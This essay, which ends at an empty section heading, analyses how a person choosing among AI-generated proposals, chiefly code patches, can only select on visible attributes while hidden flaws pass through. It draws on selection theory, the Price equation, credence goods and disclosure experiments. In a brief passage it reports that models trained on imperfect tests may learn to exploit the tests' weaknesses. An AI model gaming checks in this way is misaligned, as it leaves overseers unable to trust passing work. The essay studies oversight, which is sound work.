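# Choosing among AI proposals when some of their attributes cannot be seen

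## What a person controls by choosing among AI proposals

An AI system produces several candidate outputs, such as plans, designs, answers, research papers or pieces of software, and a person accepts one or rejects them all. This lets the person influence the result without having to produce it. How much influence they have depends on what they can perceive about each candidate before choosing.

Programmers already work this way. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can make two to four independent attempts at one request. The user then chooses one. OpenAI introduced the feature in June 2025 to help users "pick the best approach", according to an announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

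Suppose that the maintainer of a program, who decides which changes go into it, gets four patches (sets of code changes) for a bug from such an agent. She can see whether each patch passes the program's tests, how long it is and how easy it is to read. Passing has a fairly definite meaning. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests used in one well-known coding benchmark. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are used to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

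All four patches pass, but any of them might have problems that she doesn't see when she picks one. It might lose a user's data in the rare case that two saves happen at nearly the same moment. It might change the format of a file that a program run by other people reads every night. It might also duplicate some logic, so that in two years somebody spends weeks keeping the two copies consistent.

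Each patch is a proposal, and the maintainer is the selector. The generator is the AI system that wrote the four patches, including its training and the search it ran to produce them. Test results, length and readability are visible attributes because she can perceive them before choosing, with the time and tools she has. The data loss, the side effect and the maintenance cost are hidden attributes because they matter to the result but she cannot perceive them in time. Attributes she perceives but gives no weight, such as the spelling in the comments, are unvalued rather than hidden.

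She can select only for attributes she can discern. Suppose two patches look the same to her, but only one has the data-loss bug. She will pick one for some other reason, perhaps the order on the screen, because moving the bug to the other patch would change nothing she bases her choice on. Over many such choices, she will accept buggy patches about as often as the generator produces them among patches that look the same. How much her choices change the overall share of buggy patches is then a question of probability. If all four patches have the bug, she cannot avoid it by choosing among them. She can reject all four, but the next four come from the same generator.

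The generator determines how common the bug is among patches that look alike to the person choosing. This depends partly on the search and partly on the training objective, which is the quantity that training increases, such as similarity to human text, human approval or the number of tests passed. Increasing any of these can make a hidden flaw more or less common, or have no effect on how common it is.

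People usually expect human choice to work well because of the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good proposal and recognising one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace the idea to several sources. Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it, checking a solution to a computational problem can be easier than finding one, and people recognise great prose that they could never have written. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check proposals can also generate a good one by trying candidates one after another, so the gap depends on how much search is needed. This search ends in a correct answer if the check is exact, but if the check is an approximate judgement of quality, the search raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result.

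The maintainer can only judge a patch approximately by reading it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that whether checking a solution is easier than producing one depends on the task. It also depends on the attribute. She can judge a patch's length at a glance, but she has no way to check for the rare data-loss bug. The type of error matters too. Davidson and colleagues note that a model asked to check a claim about France's capital will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London", and most mistakes from a generator that writes plausible code will presumably be plausible ones, like "London".

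### Selection for a property and selection of a property

Choosing by visible attributes can also change hidden ones if the two are correlated. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used his young son's toy to explain the difference between "selection for" and "selection of" (reprinted on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of plastic discs, with smaller holes in each disc than in the one above. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom and the next smallest to the level above. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, so the black balls end up at the bottom and the pink ones just above them. The toy performs selection for small size, because size determines whether a ball fits through a hole. It also performs selection of black balls, although their colour doesn't affect where they land.

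*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) restates the definition for biology: there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Both traits spread together, but only the pumping helped organisms survive. A trait that spreads alongside a useful one can also be harmful. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection for one gene can spread a harmful one nearby, which geneticists call hitchhiking.

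The maintainer may be in the same position. Suppose she prefers short patches, and the generator tends to make patches short by leaving out error handling. The patches she chooses will then tend to lack error handling. The connection can also help her. If the generator's readable patches also tend to be carefully written, she will avoid some bugs she never saw by choosing readable patches.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that the distinction fails when two traits always occur together, because a mindless process cannot select for one and not the other. Sober answers that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that experiments routinely separate causes. A person can find out whether whisky or ice made him tipsy by trying each without the other, and biologists can disable two linked genes separately. This reply seems right, and it also applies to human selectors.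 One can give a maintainer short patches that handle errors and long patches that don't, and see which she accepts.

The link between size and colour comes from whoever filled the toy, not from the discs. If someone repainted the balls at random, the same shaking would leave the colours mixed. Salamon and Rayhawk make this point about evolution in an essay on the forum LessWrong. Whiteness does little for fitness, but bones are white because the structurally good bones available to evolution happened to be white. Which traits come along in this way varies from species to species. The maintainer chooses from patches that a model generates, so the link between readability and fewer bugs depends on the model. If choosing readable patches kept bugs down with last year's model, the same habit may do nothing with this year's, even though the patches look as good as ever.

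In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin wrote of breeders that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". He contrasted this with natural selection, which can act on every internal organ because an animal survives or dies with its whole body. Breeders pick by appearance and often never put the trait to use. For example, they feed long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food. Darwin thought selection by appearance helped to explain why domestic races differ so much on the outside and so little in their internal parts. He added that breeders can select only among variations that nature has first supplied.

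Like a breeder, the maintainer chooses before seeing the consequences. A choice made after two years of use, with every lost file and every hour of upkeep on record, would be closer to natural selection and would act on far more of the proposals' attributes.

### Why an attribute is hidden

Attributes escape a selector for different reasons, and the reason matters because it determines what would help.

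She may miss the data-loss bug because it is too subtle, such as two statements on her screen that are in the wrong order. The bug may also take too long to check for. She may suspect that two saves could collide but not have time to test a million timings. Or the bug may fall outside her expertise. Whether a save has reached the disk depends on details of the file system that she never learned, and she wouldn't learn them by spending another hour on the patch.

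Her own code contains no sign of the side effect on the other program, because the damage happens in software that belongs to someone else. She can look for signs of future maintenance work, such as duplicated logic, but even a perfect reader of code could only forecast how much there will be, because that depends on what people later need the program to do.

One flaw can be hidden for several of these reasons at once, and a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a file-system specialist who reads all four patches carefully will still know nothing about the other program.

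### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have a related classification, based on when a buyer can judge quality. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. A buyer can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before buying, but can determine experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Repair services are the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment, the car runs and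 the owner notices nothing wrong.

The maintainer's visible attributes are search qualities. Her hidden ones divide between the other two classes, roughly as follows.

| Why the attribute is hidden | What could show it before the choice | What may show it afterwards | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too subtle | A second reader, or a pointed question | A failure that someone traces to the patch | Experience; credence if nobody traces it |
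| Too costly to check | More time or more computing power | A failure in use | Experience |
| Outside her expertise | A specialist | Symptoms that she may misread | Often credence |
| Located elsewhere | Access to the other program | A complaint, if it reaches her | Experience for its users, often credence for her |
| Not yet happened | A forecast at best | The cost itself, with nothing to compare it to | Part experience, part credence |

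As for the last row, in two years the maintainer will know how many hours the code has taken her, but not how many the other three patches would have taken, so she still cannot say whether she chose well. A paper from the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, describes the same difficulty with home insulation. Weather and fuel prices change from year to year, and an owner who moved in after the insulation was installed has no earlier bill to compare with the new one.

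A buyer's control depends on which class of quality she is judging. With a search quality, she can refuse a bad product on the spot. With an experience quality, as Nelson argues, her main control is whether she buys again. Similarly, a maintainer who traces lost data to a patch can remove it and trust that generator less, but only after the first loss. With a credence quality, nothing corrects the buyer, and she may choose badly for years and still feel satisfied. Nelson also observes that a stomach remedy's claim to be the most soothing gives the buyer no information, because its makers would have reason to make the claim even if it were the least soothing on the market. A note calling a patch safe deserves similar caution when the maintainer cannot check it.

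The comparison with credence goods is limited because that literature is mostly about sellers who know more than their customers and profit from it. A patch can have a hidden flaw without any such motive, and the AI system that wrote it may have no more information about the bug than the maintainer has.

### Moving the boundary

Whether an attribute is hidden always depends on who is looking, when, and with what tools. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. This costs nothing and shows the owner that the mechanic replaced the part. An owner who can tell a worn part from a sound one also learns whether the repair was needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that a patient with a medical education may be able to judge whether a proposed treatment is necessary,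 in which case the problem might not arise.

Some evidence suggests that this changes what people get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's probability of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Knowledge may not fully explain the gap, since doctors may also differ from their patients in health or in how willing they are to have surgery. Chiu and Karni report a field experiment with taxis in Athens whose result is harder to explain by such differences. Drivers took passengers who knew less about the best routes on significantly longer detours.

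METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares an automated grader, which checks only whether a software patch passes its tests, with four active maintainers of three open-source projects. The maintainers read 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had in fact adopted). Some of the rejected patches did not properly fix the bug, some broke other code, and some were badly written. The grader could not detect these faults, which were visible to a person who knew the project.

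The patches came from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that later models might do better, so the proportion may well have changed. The maintainers also worked on old versions of the code, where the projects' usual automatic checks could not run. They had to judge by reading, with only the assurance that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. With those checks, they might have caught faults that they missed.

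## How selection changes the rate of hidden flaws

A short calculation shows how far the maintainer can raise or lower her share of buggy patches by picking on looks.

### Deriving the identity

Let v stand for everything she perceives about a patch before choosing. Group the patches she accepts by v, so that all the patches in a group look the same to her. The flaw rate among her accepted patches is the average of the groups' flaw rates, weighted by the size of each group:

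P(flaw | chosen) = Σᵥ P(flaw | v, chosen) × P(v | chosen)

P means probability, the bar means "given", and Σᵥ is a sum over every possible look. This much is true of any choice. Now suppose that she bases her choice only on v, apart from things that have no connection with the flaw, such as a coin toss between two equal candidates. Among patches with the same look, the ones she accepts are then just as likely to be flawed as the ones she passes over. So P(flaw | v, chosen) equals P(flaw | v), the rate at which the generator puts the flaw into patches with that look:

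P(flaw | chosen) = Σᵥ P(flaw | v) × P(v | chosen)

The generator determines the flaw rate for each look. When the maintainer accepts more patches of one look and fewer of another, she changes each look's share of the patches she accepts. Her overall flaw rate is the average of the looks' flaw rates, weighted by those shares, so no preference about looks can take it below the lowest of these rates or above the highest.

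### Polished and plain patches

Suppose 30% of the generator's patches look polished, and 20% of those have the data-loss bug. The other 70% look plain, and 10% of those have the bug. The overall flaw rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%.

The maintainer gets four independent patches and takes a polished one whenever there is one. All four are plain with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so she accepts a polished patch 76% of the time. The flaw rate among the patches she accepts is 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 10% = 17.6%, compared with 13% if she picked at random.

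Asking for more patches raises her flaw rate further, toward a limit of 20%. With ten, she almost always finds a polished one, and the rate is 19.7%. If she preferred plain patches instead, asking for four would give a rate of 10.1%. Refusing every polished patch would give exactly 10%, the lowest rate she can reach by selecting on looks.

### More attempts at the same task

A similar ceiling appears in experiments where the selector is a program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models attempt short programming tasks until an attempt passed the task's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which passing programs were correct. Here v is either pass or fail, and the procedure accepts only passes. With an unlimited budget, its accuracy on a task is the share of passing programs that are correct, and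 more attempts cannot raise it. Weaker models had lower shares, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. These models are now old, but newer ones face the same kind of ceiling.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. It compared automatic with manual grading as models generated more solutions to each problem. Manual grading gave lower accuracy at every number of solutions.

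Stroebl and his co-authors also found that the share of wrong programs among accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, which seems to contradict the identity. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. In their model of one system, Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests reject three quarters of wrong programs and no correct ones, so 3.6% of passing programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. With one attempt per task, most passing programs come from easy tasks, and about 16% of all passing programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, every hard task eventually yields a passing program too, and the share of wrong programs rises to 28%. The flaw rate for each kind of task stays the same, but hard tasks account for more of the accepted programs.

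So the maintainer should treat the difficulty of the bug as part of v. If the agent failed the tests thirty times before producing the patch, she has reason to trust it less, but she can take this into account only if the agent reports the number of failures. Extra attempts can also do more harm than good. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even when computing was free.

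### The limits for any choice

The 10% and 20% limits apply to a maintainer who chooses by polish alone. Wider limits apply to every possible way of choosing, including one that uses information she doesn't have. Let p be the overall flaw rate and k the number of patches. She must accept a flawed patch if all k are flawed and cannot if none is, so her flaw rate lies between the probability that all are flawed and the probability that at least one is. For independent patches, these are pᵏ and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

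With p = 13% and four patches, there are three cases to compare:

- If looks say nothing about the flaw, her rate stays at 13%.
- If she sees the flaw perfectly and avoids it, her rate is 0.13⁴, or about 0.03%. It would be zero if she also rejected all four whenever all four had the flaw.
- If something makes her pick a flawed patch whenever there is one, her rate is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 42.7%. This could happen if the flaw itself makes a patch shorter and she always takes the shortest.

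The upper limit is never more than kp, which here is 52%, so it stays low when flaws are rare and the set is small. If one patch in ten thousand has a flaw, choosing among four can raise the rate to at most four in ten thousand. But even for rare flaws, the limit can be high when an automated search sifts many candidates before showing her any. If one candidate in a thousand has a flaw and the search sifts a thousand candidates, the upper limit is 63%.

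The lower limit depends heavily on whether the patches' flaws are independent. Four patches that one model wrote for one request may well share a mistake. In the extreme case, either all four have the bug or none does, and both limits become 13%. Being able to see the bug would then not help her choose among them. The kp limit holds with or without independence.

### Which way the visible attribute points

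Whether a preference for polish helps depends on how polish correlates with the flaw in the generator's output. Only this correlation varies in the table; the overall flaw rate stays at 13% and the share of polished patches at 30%. The maintainer always takes a polished patch when one is available.

| Polish goes with | Flaw rate, polished | Flaw rate, plain | Accepted from 4 | Accepted from 10 | Limit |
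|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flaws | 6% | 16% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 6% |
| Neither more nor fewer | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| More flaws | 20% | 10% | 17.6% | 19.7% | 20% |

In every row, she sees equally polished patches at the same rate and feels equally well served, so she could find out which row she is in only from measurements of the flaw.

Some visible attributes of AI systems' answers help identify the correct ones. In *UniScale* (2026), an automatic verifier scored 105,840 answers, and the correlation between score and correctness was 0.51. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time (counting ties as half). Picking answers by that score would reduce errors a good deal but still leave many.

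Readability was also a sign of correctness in the programming experiments. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow conventions about naming, line length and comments. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set broke these conventions more often than correct programs did. In the invented example, by contrast, more polished proposals tend to have more flaws. Like any such link, the one between readability and correctness may not hold for another model.

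### Covariance and correlated response

Biologists have a general form of this calculation. George Price published it in 1970 and 1972, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a short derivation. Let z be some property of each member of a population and w its fitness, meaning its relative contribution to the next population. The change in the average of z is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

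Here w̄ is average fitness, and E means an average over the population. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if members with high w tend to have high z. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to everything else that alters z between one population and the next.

To apply Price's equation to patches, let z be 1 for a flawed patch and 0 for a sound one, and let w be proportional to the patch's chance of acceptance. Price meant the equation to cover selection of any kind, so it can be used here. Accepting a patch doesn't alter its code, so the second term is zero and only the covariance term remains. When patches are either polished or not, that term equals the change in the share of polished patches multiplied by the difference in flaw rates between the two groups. Here it is (76% − 30%) × (20% − 10%), or 4.6 percentage points, which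 is the rise from 13% to 17.6%.

Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Frank agrees in the sense that it is a mathematical identity, but he thinks it is valuable because it separates selection from everything else. The identity for patches has the same status. It shows that the maintainer needs P(flaw | v), but she cannot use it to calculate her flaw rate until somebody has measured that probability.

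Many visible attributes are scores, not yes-or-no properties. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates a result by David and Galambos for a visible and a hidden trait that jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). When a candidate is selected by its rank on the visible trait, its hidden trait shifts on average by the correlation times the shift in the visible trait, both in standard deviations. The best of four candidates is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on the visible trait, so with a correlation of 0.3, the hidden trait shifts by about 0.31. According to the paper, the variance left in the hidden trait is at least 1 minus the squared correlation, or 91% of the original in this example. Selection can therefore noticeably shift a hidden attribute's average over many choices while leaving its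 value in any one choice almost unpredictable.

When selecting for one trait changes another, breeders call the change in the second trait a correlated response. Its size depends on how strongly they select, how heritable the two traits are, and the genetic correlation between them. The genetic correlation is the part that parents can pass on, and it may be much larger than the correlation observed in the animals themselves. One study of turkeys, cited in *Genetic basis of leg health and its relationship with body weight*, found genetic correlations of 0.31 to 0.49 between body weight and poor leg structure. The correlations observed in the birds were only 0.04 to 0.13, so a breeder looking at them would have seen almost no connection.

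### Leg disorders in broiler chickens

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, are a well-documented case. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that growth rates rose from 25 to 100 grams a day over 50 years of intense selection. For the study, trained assessors scored the walking of about 51,000 birds in 176 British flocks from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or worse, a level at which earlier studies with painkillers suggest that birds can be in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk. The figures exclude severely lame birds that farms had already culled, and they cover only companies that volunteered.

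The survey linked poor walking to breed and to conditions that speed growth, such as short periods of darkness, which leave birds more time to eat. It had no unselected flock for comparison, so it cannot show by itself how much of the lameness came from breeding. Kapell, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, estimated genetic correlations of 0.09 to 0.37 between body weight and various leg defects. All were unfavourable, though most were modest, so breeders who selected on weight alone would expect these defects to increase.

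Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, warn against blaming leg problems on selection for growth alone. Breeders changed breast size and body proportions at the same time, and feed, exercise and infection matter too. A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between production types, but it examined only birds that had died or that farms had put down, so it is weak evidence about lameness in living birds. A correlated response seems a good explanation for part of the problem, though nobody has shown that it explains all 27.6%.

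Lameness in chickens is easy to see, so some of this damage was probably unvalued rather than hidden. The arithmetic is the same for any attribute that doesn't enter the choice. Other leg defects were hidden, such as tibial dyschondroplasia, a cartilage defect in the leg bone that can be present in a bird that walks normally. From 1990 the breeding company Aviagen used a low-intensity X-ray device to look for it in males that had already passed a physical examination, and rejected those that had it. Kapell and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, report that its prevalence fell steadily until 2006, rose when a more accurate device came into use, then fell again. They did not correct these trends for changes in feed or lighting, so selection may not explain all of the declines. Still, the X-ray separated birds that had looked alike into two groups with different flaw rates, which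 gave the breeders something new to select on.

### When the generator learns from the choices

The identity assumes that the generator is fixed and that the choice uses only v. The second assumption is easy to satisfy by including in v whatever else informs the choice, such as the maintainer's hunch about a patch or the result of an imperfect test. If the agent lists its highest-rated patches first, v should also include the order on the screen, because the agent's rating may be related to the flaw.

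A changing generator causes more trouble, as chicken breeding illustrates. A breeder in the 1950s could presumably have looked through any number of chicks without finding one that gained 100 grams a day. Growth quadrupled because the birds selected in each generation became the parents of the next, so each round of selection started from a different population.

The same can happen with patches if developers train the next version of the generator on the maintainer's choices. Suppose the new version makes every patch look polished, and 30% of its patches have the bug. She can no longer use polish to choose between patches, so 30% of the patches she accepts have the bug, well above the old ceiling of 20%. The rate could also fall to 5% if training on her choices taught the model to take the care that used to go with another quality she liked. The outcome depends on the training objective.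 Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect tests may learn to exploit the tests' weaknesses.

In Price's equation, the change in the generator appears in the second term, which is no longer zero. Frank notes that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. The identity still holds for each version of the generator, with that version's own flaw rates. Anyone who has measured P(flaw | v) therefore has to measure it again after each retraining and after a change to the search that picks which patches the maintainer sees.

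## Telling what the selector cannot see from what the selector does not value

Suppose an agent offers the maintainer two patches for the same bug. The short patch no longer writes a log entry when a save fails, and the long patch keeps the entry. She takes the short one. Over a year of similar pairs, the missing entry never affects which patch she picks. Her choices would be the same whether she hadn't noticed that the entry was missing or had noticed and not minded because she never reads the log.

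One can write an attribute's influence on choices as s × b, where s is the share of choices in which the selector notices the attribute and b is the influence it would have if she always noticed it. The product is zero if either factor is zero. A small product could mean that she cares a lot about the attribute but rarely notices it, or that she always notices it but hardly cares. A longer record of the same kind of choices gives a better estimate of the product but doesn't separate the factors.

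A third possibility, when the decision follows a rule or involves several people, is that somebody sees the attribute and cares about it but it has no influence on the choice. For example, a colleague might notice the missing log entry and object in a comment, while the project automatically accepts the shortest patch that passes the tests.

Asking the maintainer whether she cares about log entries is of limited help, because asking makes her aware of the attribute and she can say yes without giving anything up. We learn more by seeing what she gives up for a log entry once she knows that one patch lacks it.

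### The disclosure test

The test is to tell the selector about the attribute before she chooses, keep the proposals the same, and see whether her choices change. If the disclosure works, s rises to about 1 and the attribute's influence becomes b. If the attribute had no influence before but now has some, it was hidden. If it still has none, she doesn't value it.

One maintainer makes too few choices for this, so suppose 300 maintainers at a large company each choose between the short and the long patch. They are then randomly assigned to three groups of 100 and choose again, with a different note beside the short patch in each group. The shares below are invented.

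| Note beside the short patch at the second choice | Chose short at first | Chose short the second time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 69% |
| "Lists its imported files in a different order" | 70% | 64% |
| "Writes no log entry when a save fails" | 70% | 38% |

The note about the log reduced the short patch's share by 32 percentage points, but a note about something trivial reduced it by 6. The difference, 26 points, is a better estimate of the log entry's own effect. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. A good many maintainers would therefore have minded the missing entry if they had known about it. But 38% chose the short patch even when they knew what it lacked, so better tools for spotting missing log entries would not change their choice.

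If the last group had stayed at 64%, that alone would not have shown that the maintainers didn't value the entry, because they might have skipped or misunderstood the note. A follow-up question, such as where they would look after a failed save, would show who had understood it. Only maintainers who answered correctly and still took the short patch would be evidence that maintainers don't value the entry.

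The share can also stay the same when people switch in both directions. If 20 maintainers switch to the long patch because they want the entry, and 20 switch to the short one because they think the log is cluttered, the share doesn't change even though the note affected 40 people. Comparing each person's choices before and after seeing the note reveals these switches.

### What else a disclosure can change

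A note can persuade people regardless of what it says. Maintainers may assume the log matters because someone mentioned it, or they may try to give the answer the experimenter seems to want. The trivial note in the example is meant to measure this effect, but it is an imperfect measure because people may find the note odd and ignore it.

The note can also change what maintainers believe about a patch's other attributes. A maintainer who learns that a patch drops a log entry may suspect that its author was careless elsewhere, raise her estimate of the data-loss risk, and reject the patch for that reason. One could reduce this problem by giving all the groups the same evidence about the rest of the patch, or by asking them what else they inferred from the note.

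Too much attention is harder to rule out. When one attribute is shown in large type and twenty others are not mentioned, people may give it more weight than they would after thinking about all of them. An estimate of b from their informed choices would then be too high. It helps to disclose the attribute together with its drawback (here, forty more lines of code to maintain), to present several attributes at once, and to check whether the effect lasts after the novelty wears off.

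People can also perceive an attribute without being able to judge it. The psychologist Christopher Hsee called this problem evaluability. In his best-known example, people consider two second-hand music dictionaries, one with more entries but a torn cover. When people judged each dictionary alone, they offered more for the intact one, because they knew a torn cover was bad but didn't know whether the number of entries was high. When they saw both together, they offered more for the one with more entries.

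The maintainer might have the same trouble with a note that a patch uses 340 megabytes of memory. If she ignores it, she may care about memory but not know what figure is normal. Showing her the figures for all four patches would help, and so would telling her how much memory her users' machines have. So a person who accepts or rejects a single proposal may give weight to different attributes than someone who compares several, even with the same facts.

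### Sales tax and light bulbs

Economists have run this kind of test on shoppers. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, studied a supermarket in Northern California where shelf prices excluded the 7.375% sales tax added at the register. For three weeks in early 2006, they placed tags showing the total with tax beneath the shelf prices of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They repeated the original price on each new tag and used the store's font so that customers wouldn't think the price had gone up.

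Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% compared with untagged products in the same aisle and with toiletries in two similar stores. In these product groups, a 1% price increase reduces sales by 1 to 1.5%, so a 7.375% increase would reduce them by about 7 to 11%. The tags did not change what customers paid, but they had at least about three quarters of the effect of a real price increase of that size, so most customers had evidently been ignoring the tax.

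Chetty and colleagues also checked whether people understood the tags by asking students to work out the bill for two products in a photograph. With the ordinary tags, 18% came within 25 cents of the total including tax, and with the new tags 75% did. This makes it unlikely that many shoppers thought the new tags meant an additional tax. But the economists acknowledge that the 750 new tags could have discouraged people from buying from the aisle for some other reason.

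For that reason they also looked at beer, using data on American states from 1970 to 2003. The posted price of beer includes excise tax, while sales tax is added at the register. Increases in the excise tax reduced consumption by about ten times as much as similar increases in the sales tax, and the difference persisted over time. This comparison needs no disclosure, because a dollar of either tax costs the buyer the same. That means b should be the same for both, and any difference in response must come from s. (Sales tax also applies to other goods, but they calculate that this cannot explain a gap of that size.) A similar comparison might sometimes be possible with patches. If maintainers reject a patch whose one-second delay shows up in the test report, but accept one whose one-second delay shows up only in daily use, they probably haven't noticed the delay in the patch they accepted.

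The shoppers mostly knew which products were taxed. In a survey, the median person answered correctly for seven of eight products. They could have added the tax themselves but generally didn't while shopping. So the tax, unlike the data-loss bug, was hidden only in a weak sense, and a little more attention was enough to reveal it.

Buyers may also know about an attribute and still not give it decisive weight, as light bulbs show. Energy-efficient bulbs can save their owners money, yet many people don't buy them. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) used two randomised experiments to measure how far poor information and inattention to energy costs explain this. One design gave people information and compared their choices before and after. J-PAL's research summary, *The Lightbulb Paradox*, reports a sample of 2,620 survey participants.

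Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may make people better off, but that poor information and inattention alone do not justify banning incandescent ones. Whether these problems justify a ban depends on how many buyers would still want the old bulb after learning the running costs, perhaps for its light or its lower price. Likewise, before a project forbids every patch with some unpopular attribute, it should find out how many maintainers would still choose such a patch with full knowledge.

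If no competitor warns buyers about a hidden attribute, that is weak evidence that buyers don't care about it. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson gave a reason in 2006. They called a product's attributes shrouded when sellers keep them out of buyers' sight, as a hotel might with its minibar prices. Suppose a hotel with fair minibar prices advertises how much its rivals charge for drinks. Guests who learn this may book a rival's cheap room and bring their own. The hotel has then paid to educate customers and gained none, so sellers can stay silent even in a competitive market.

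### The air-conditioner dispute

In April 2022, two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether buyers of a popular air conditioner couldn't see its main flaw or had accepted it. Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes a portable unit with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. The unit draws in room air, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry the heat out of the window through a single hose. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air blown out. A second hose avoids most of this leakage by supplying outdoor air to carry the heat away.

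Wentworth found no mention of the leak in the reviews, even the one-star ones. He argued that buyers feel cool air in front of the unit and don't connect it with warm air entering elsewhere, so nobody has a reason to fix the problem. He expected AI to have many such problems, which people would not fix because they never noticed them.

Christiano replied that a single hose loses perhaps 25–30% of the efficiency, and that many people reasonably accept this for convenience. He also thought that buyers could perceive most of the loss, since they judge a unit mainly by how cool it makes them and the room, and that the part that might mislead them was more like 10%. Wentworth answered that even the official efficiency rating hid the flaw, because 80% of its weight fell on a test in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air.

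Wentworth and Christiano agreed to measure how far an air conditioner keeps a room below the outdoor temperature with one hose and with two. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth planned to test his own single-hose unit in a bedroom, with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the temperature difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was that the difference would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

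Both were wrong on this measure. Wentworth's *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports increases of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the unit off, so much of the difference was not due to the air conditioner. Wentworth therefore compared the room's temperature with the unit on to its temperature with the unit off. On the high setting, this gave 2.6°F of cooling with one hose and 5.1°F with two, roughly the doubling he had expected.

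He warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis chosen after the fact, and a commenter pointed out that the test with the unit off took place in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Allowing for this reduces the gain to about 60% on high and 30% on low. Christiano kept to his estimate of a 25–30% loss, then raised it to 35–40% to allow for humidity. That is equivalent to a 54–67% gain from adding the hose, which is above Wentworth's original threshold. A single test in one room can't settle the figure, but the flaw is probably substantial.

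Wentworth also claimed that buyers would not choose a single hose if they recognised the problem, which the experiment did not test because it had no buyers in it. He inferred their preference from the cost of a hose, which he put at about $20, compared with $300–500 for the unit. Commenters with experience of making products disagreed, arguing that a proper two-hose design may also need another fan, more internal ducting and a bigger box, and that it gives the owner a second hose to attach.

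The participants' accounts of their own purchases support both explanations. Wentworth had bought his unit without knowing that single-hose models existed, and was confused to find only one hose in the box. Another commenter knew about two-hose units and the physics behind them, but still bought a single-hose one because it was cheaper and he expected to move it every day. A Dutch commenter found that only 3 of 694 models at a large retailer had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market was meeting buyers' needs. But one would expect the same figure if buyers didn't know what the second hose was for.

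A shop could test this directly by showing some customers how far each unit would cool a typical bedroom on a 90°F day, next to its price, noise and number of hoses, and comparing their purchases with those of customers who see the usual page. If most of the informed customers chose two-hose units, Wentworth would be right about them. Neither he nor Christiano ran such a test. Until someone does, it seems most likely that some buyers miss the flaw and others accept it, in unknown proportions.

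### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

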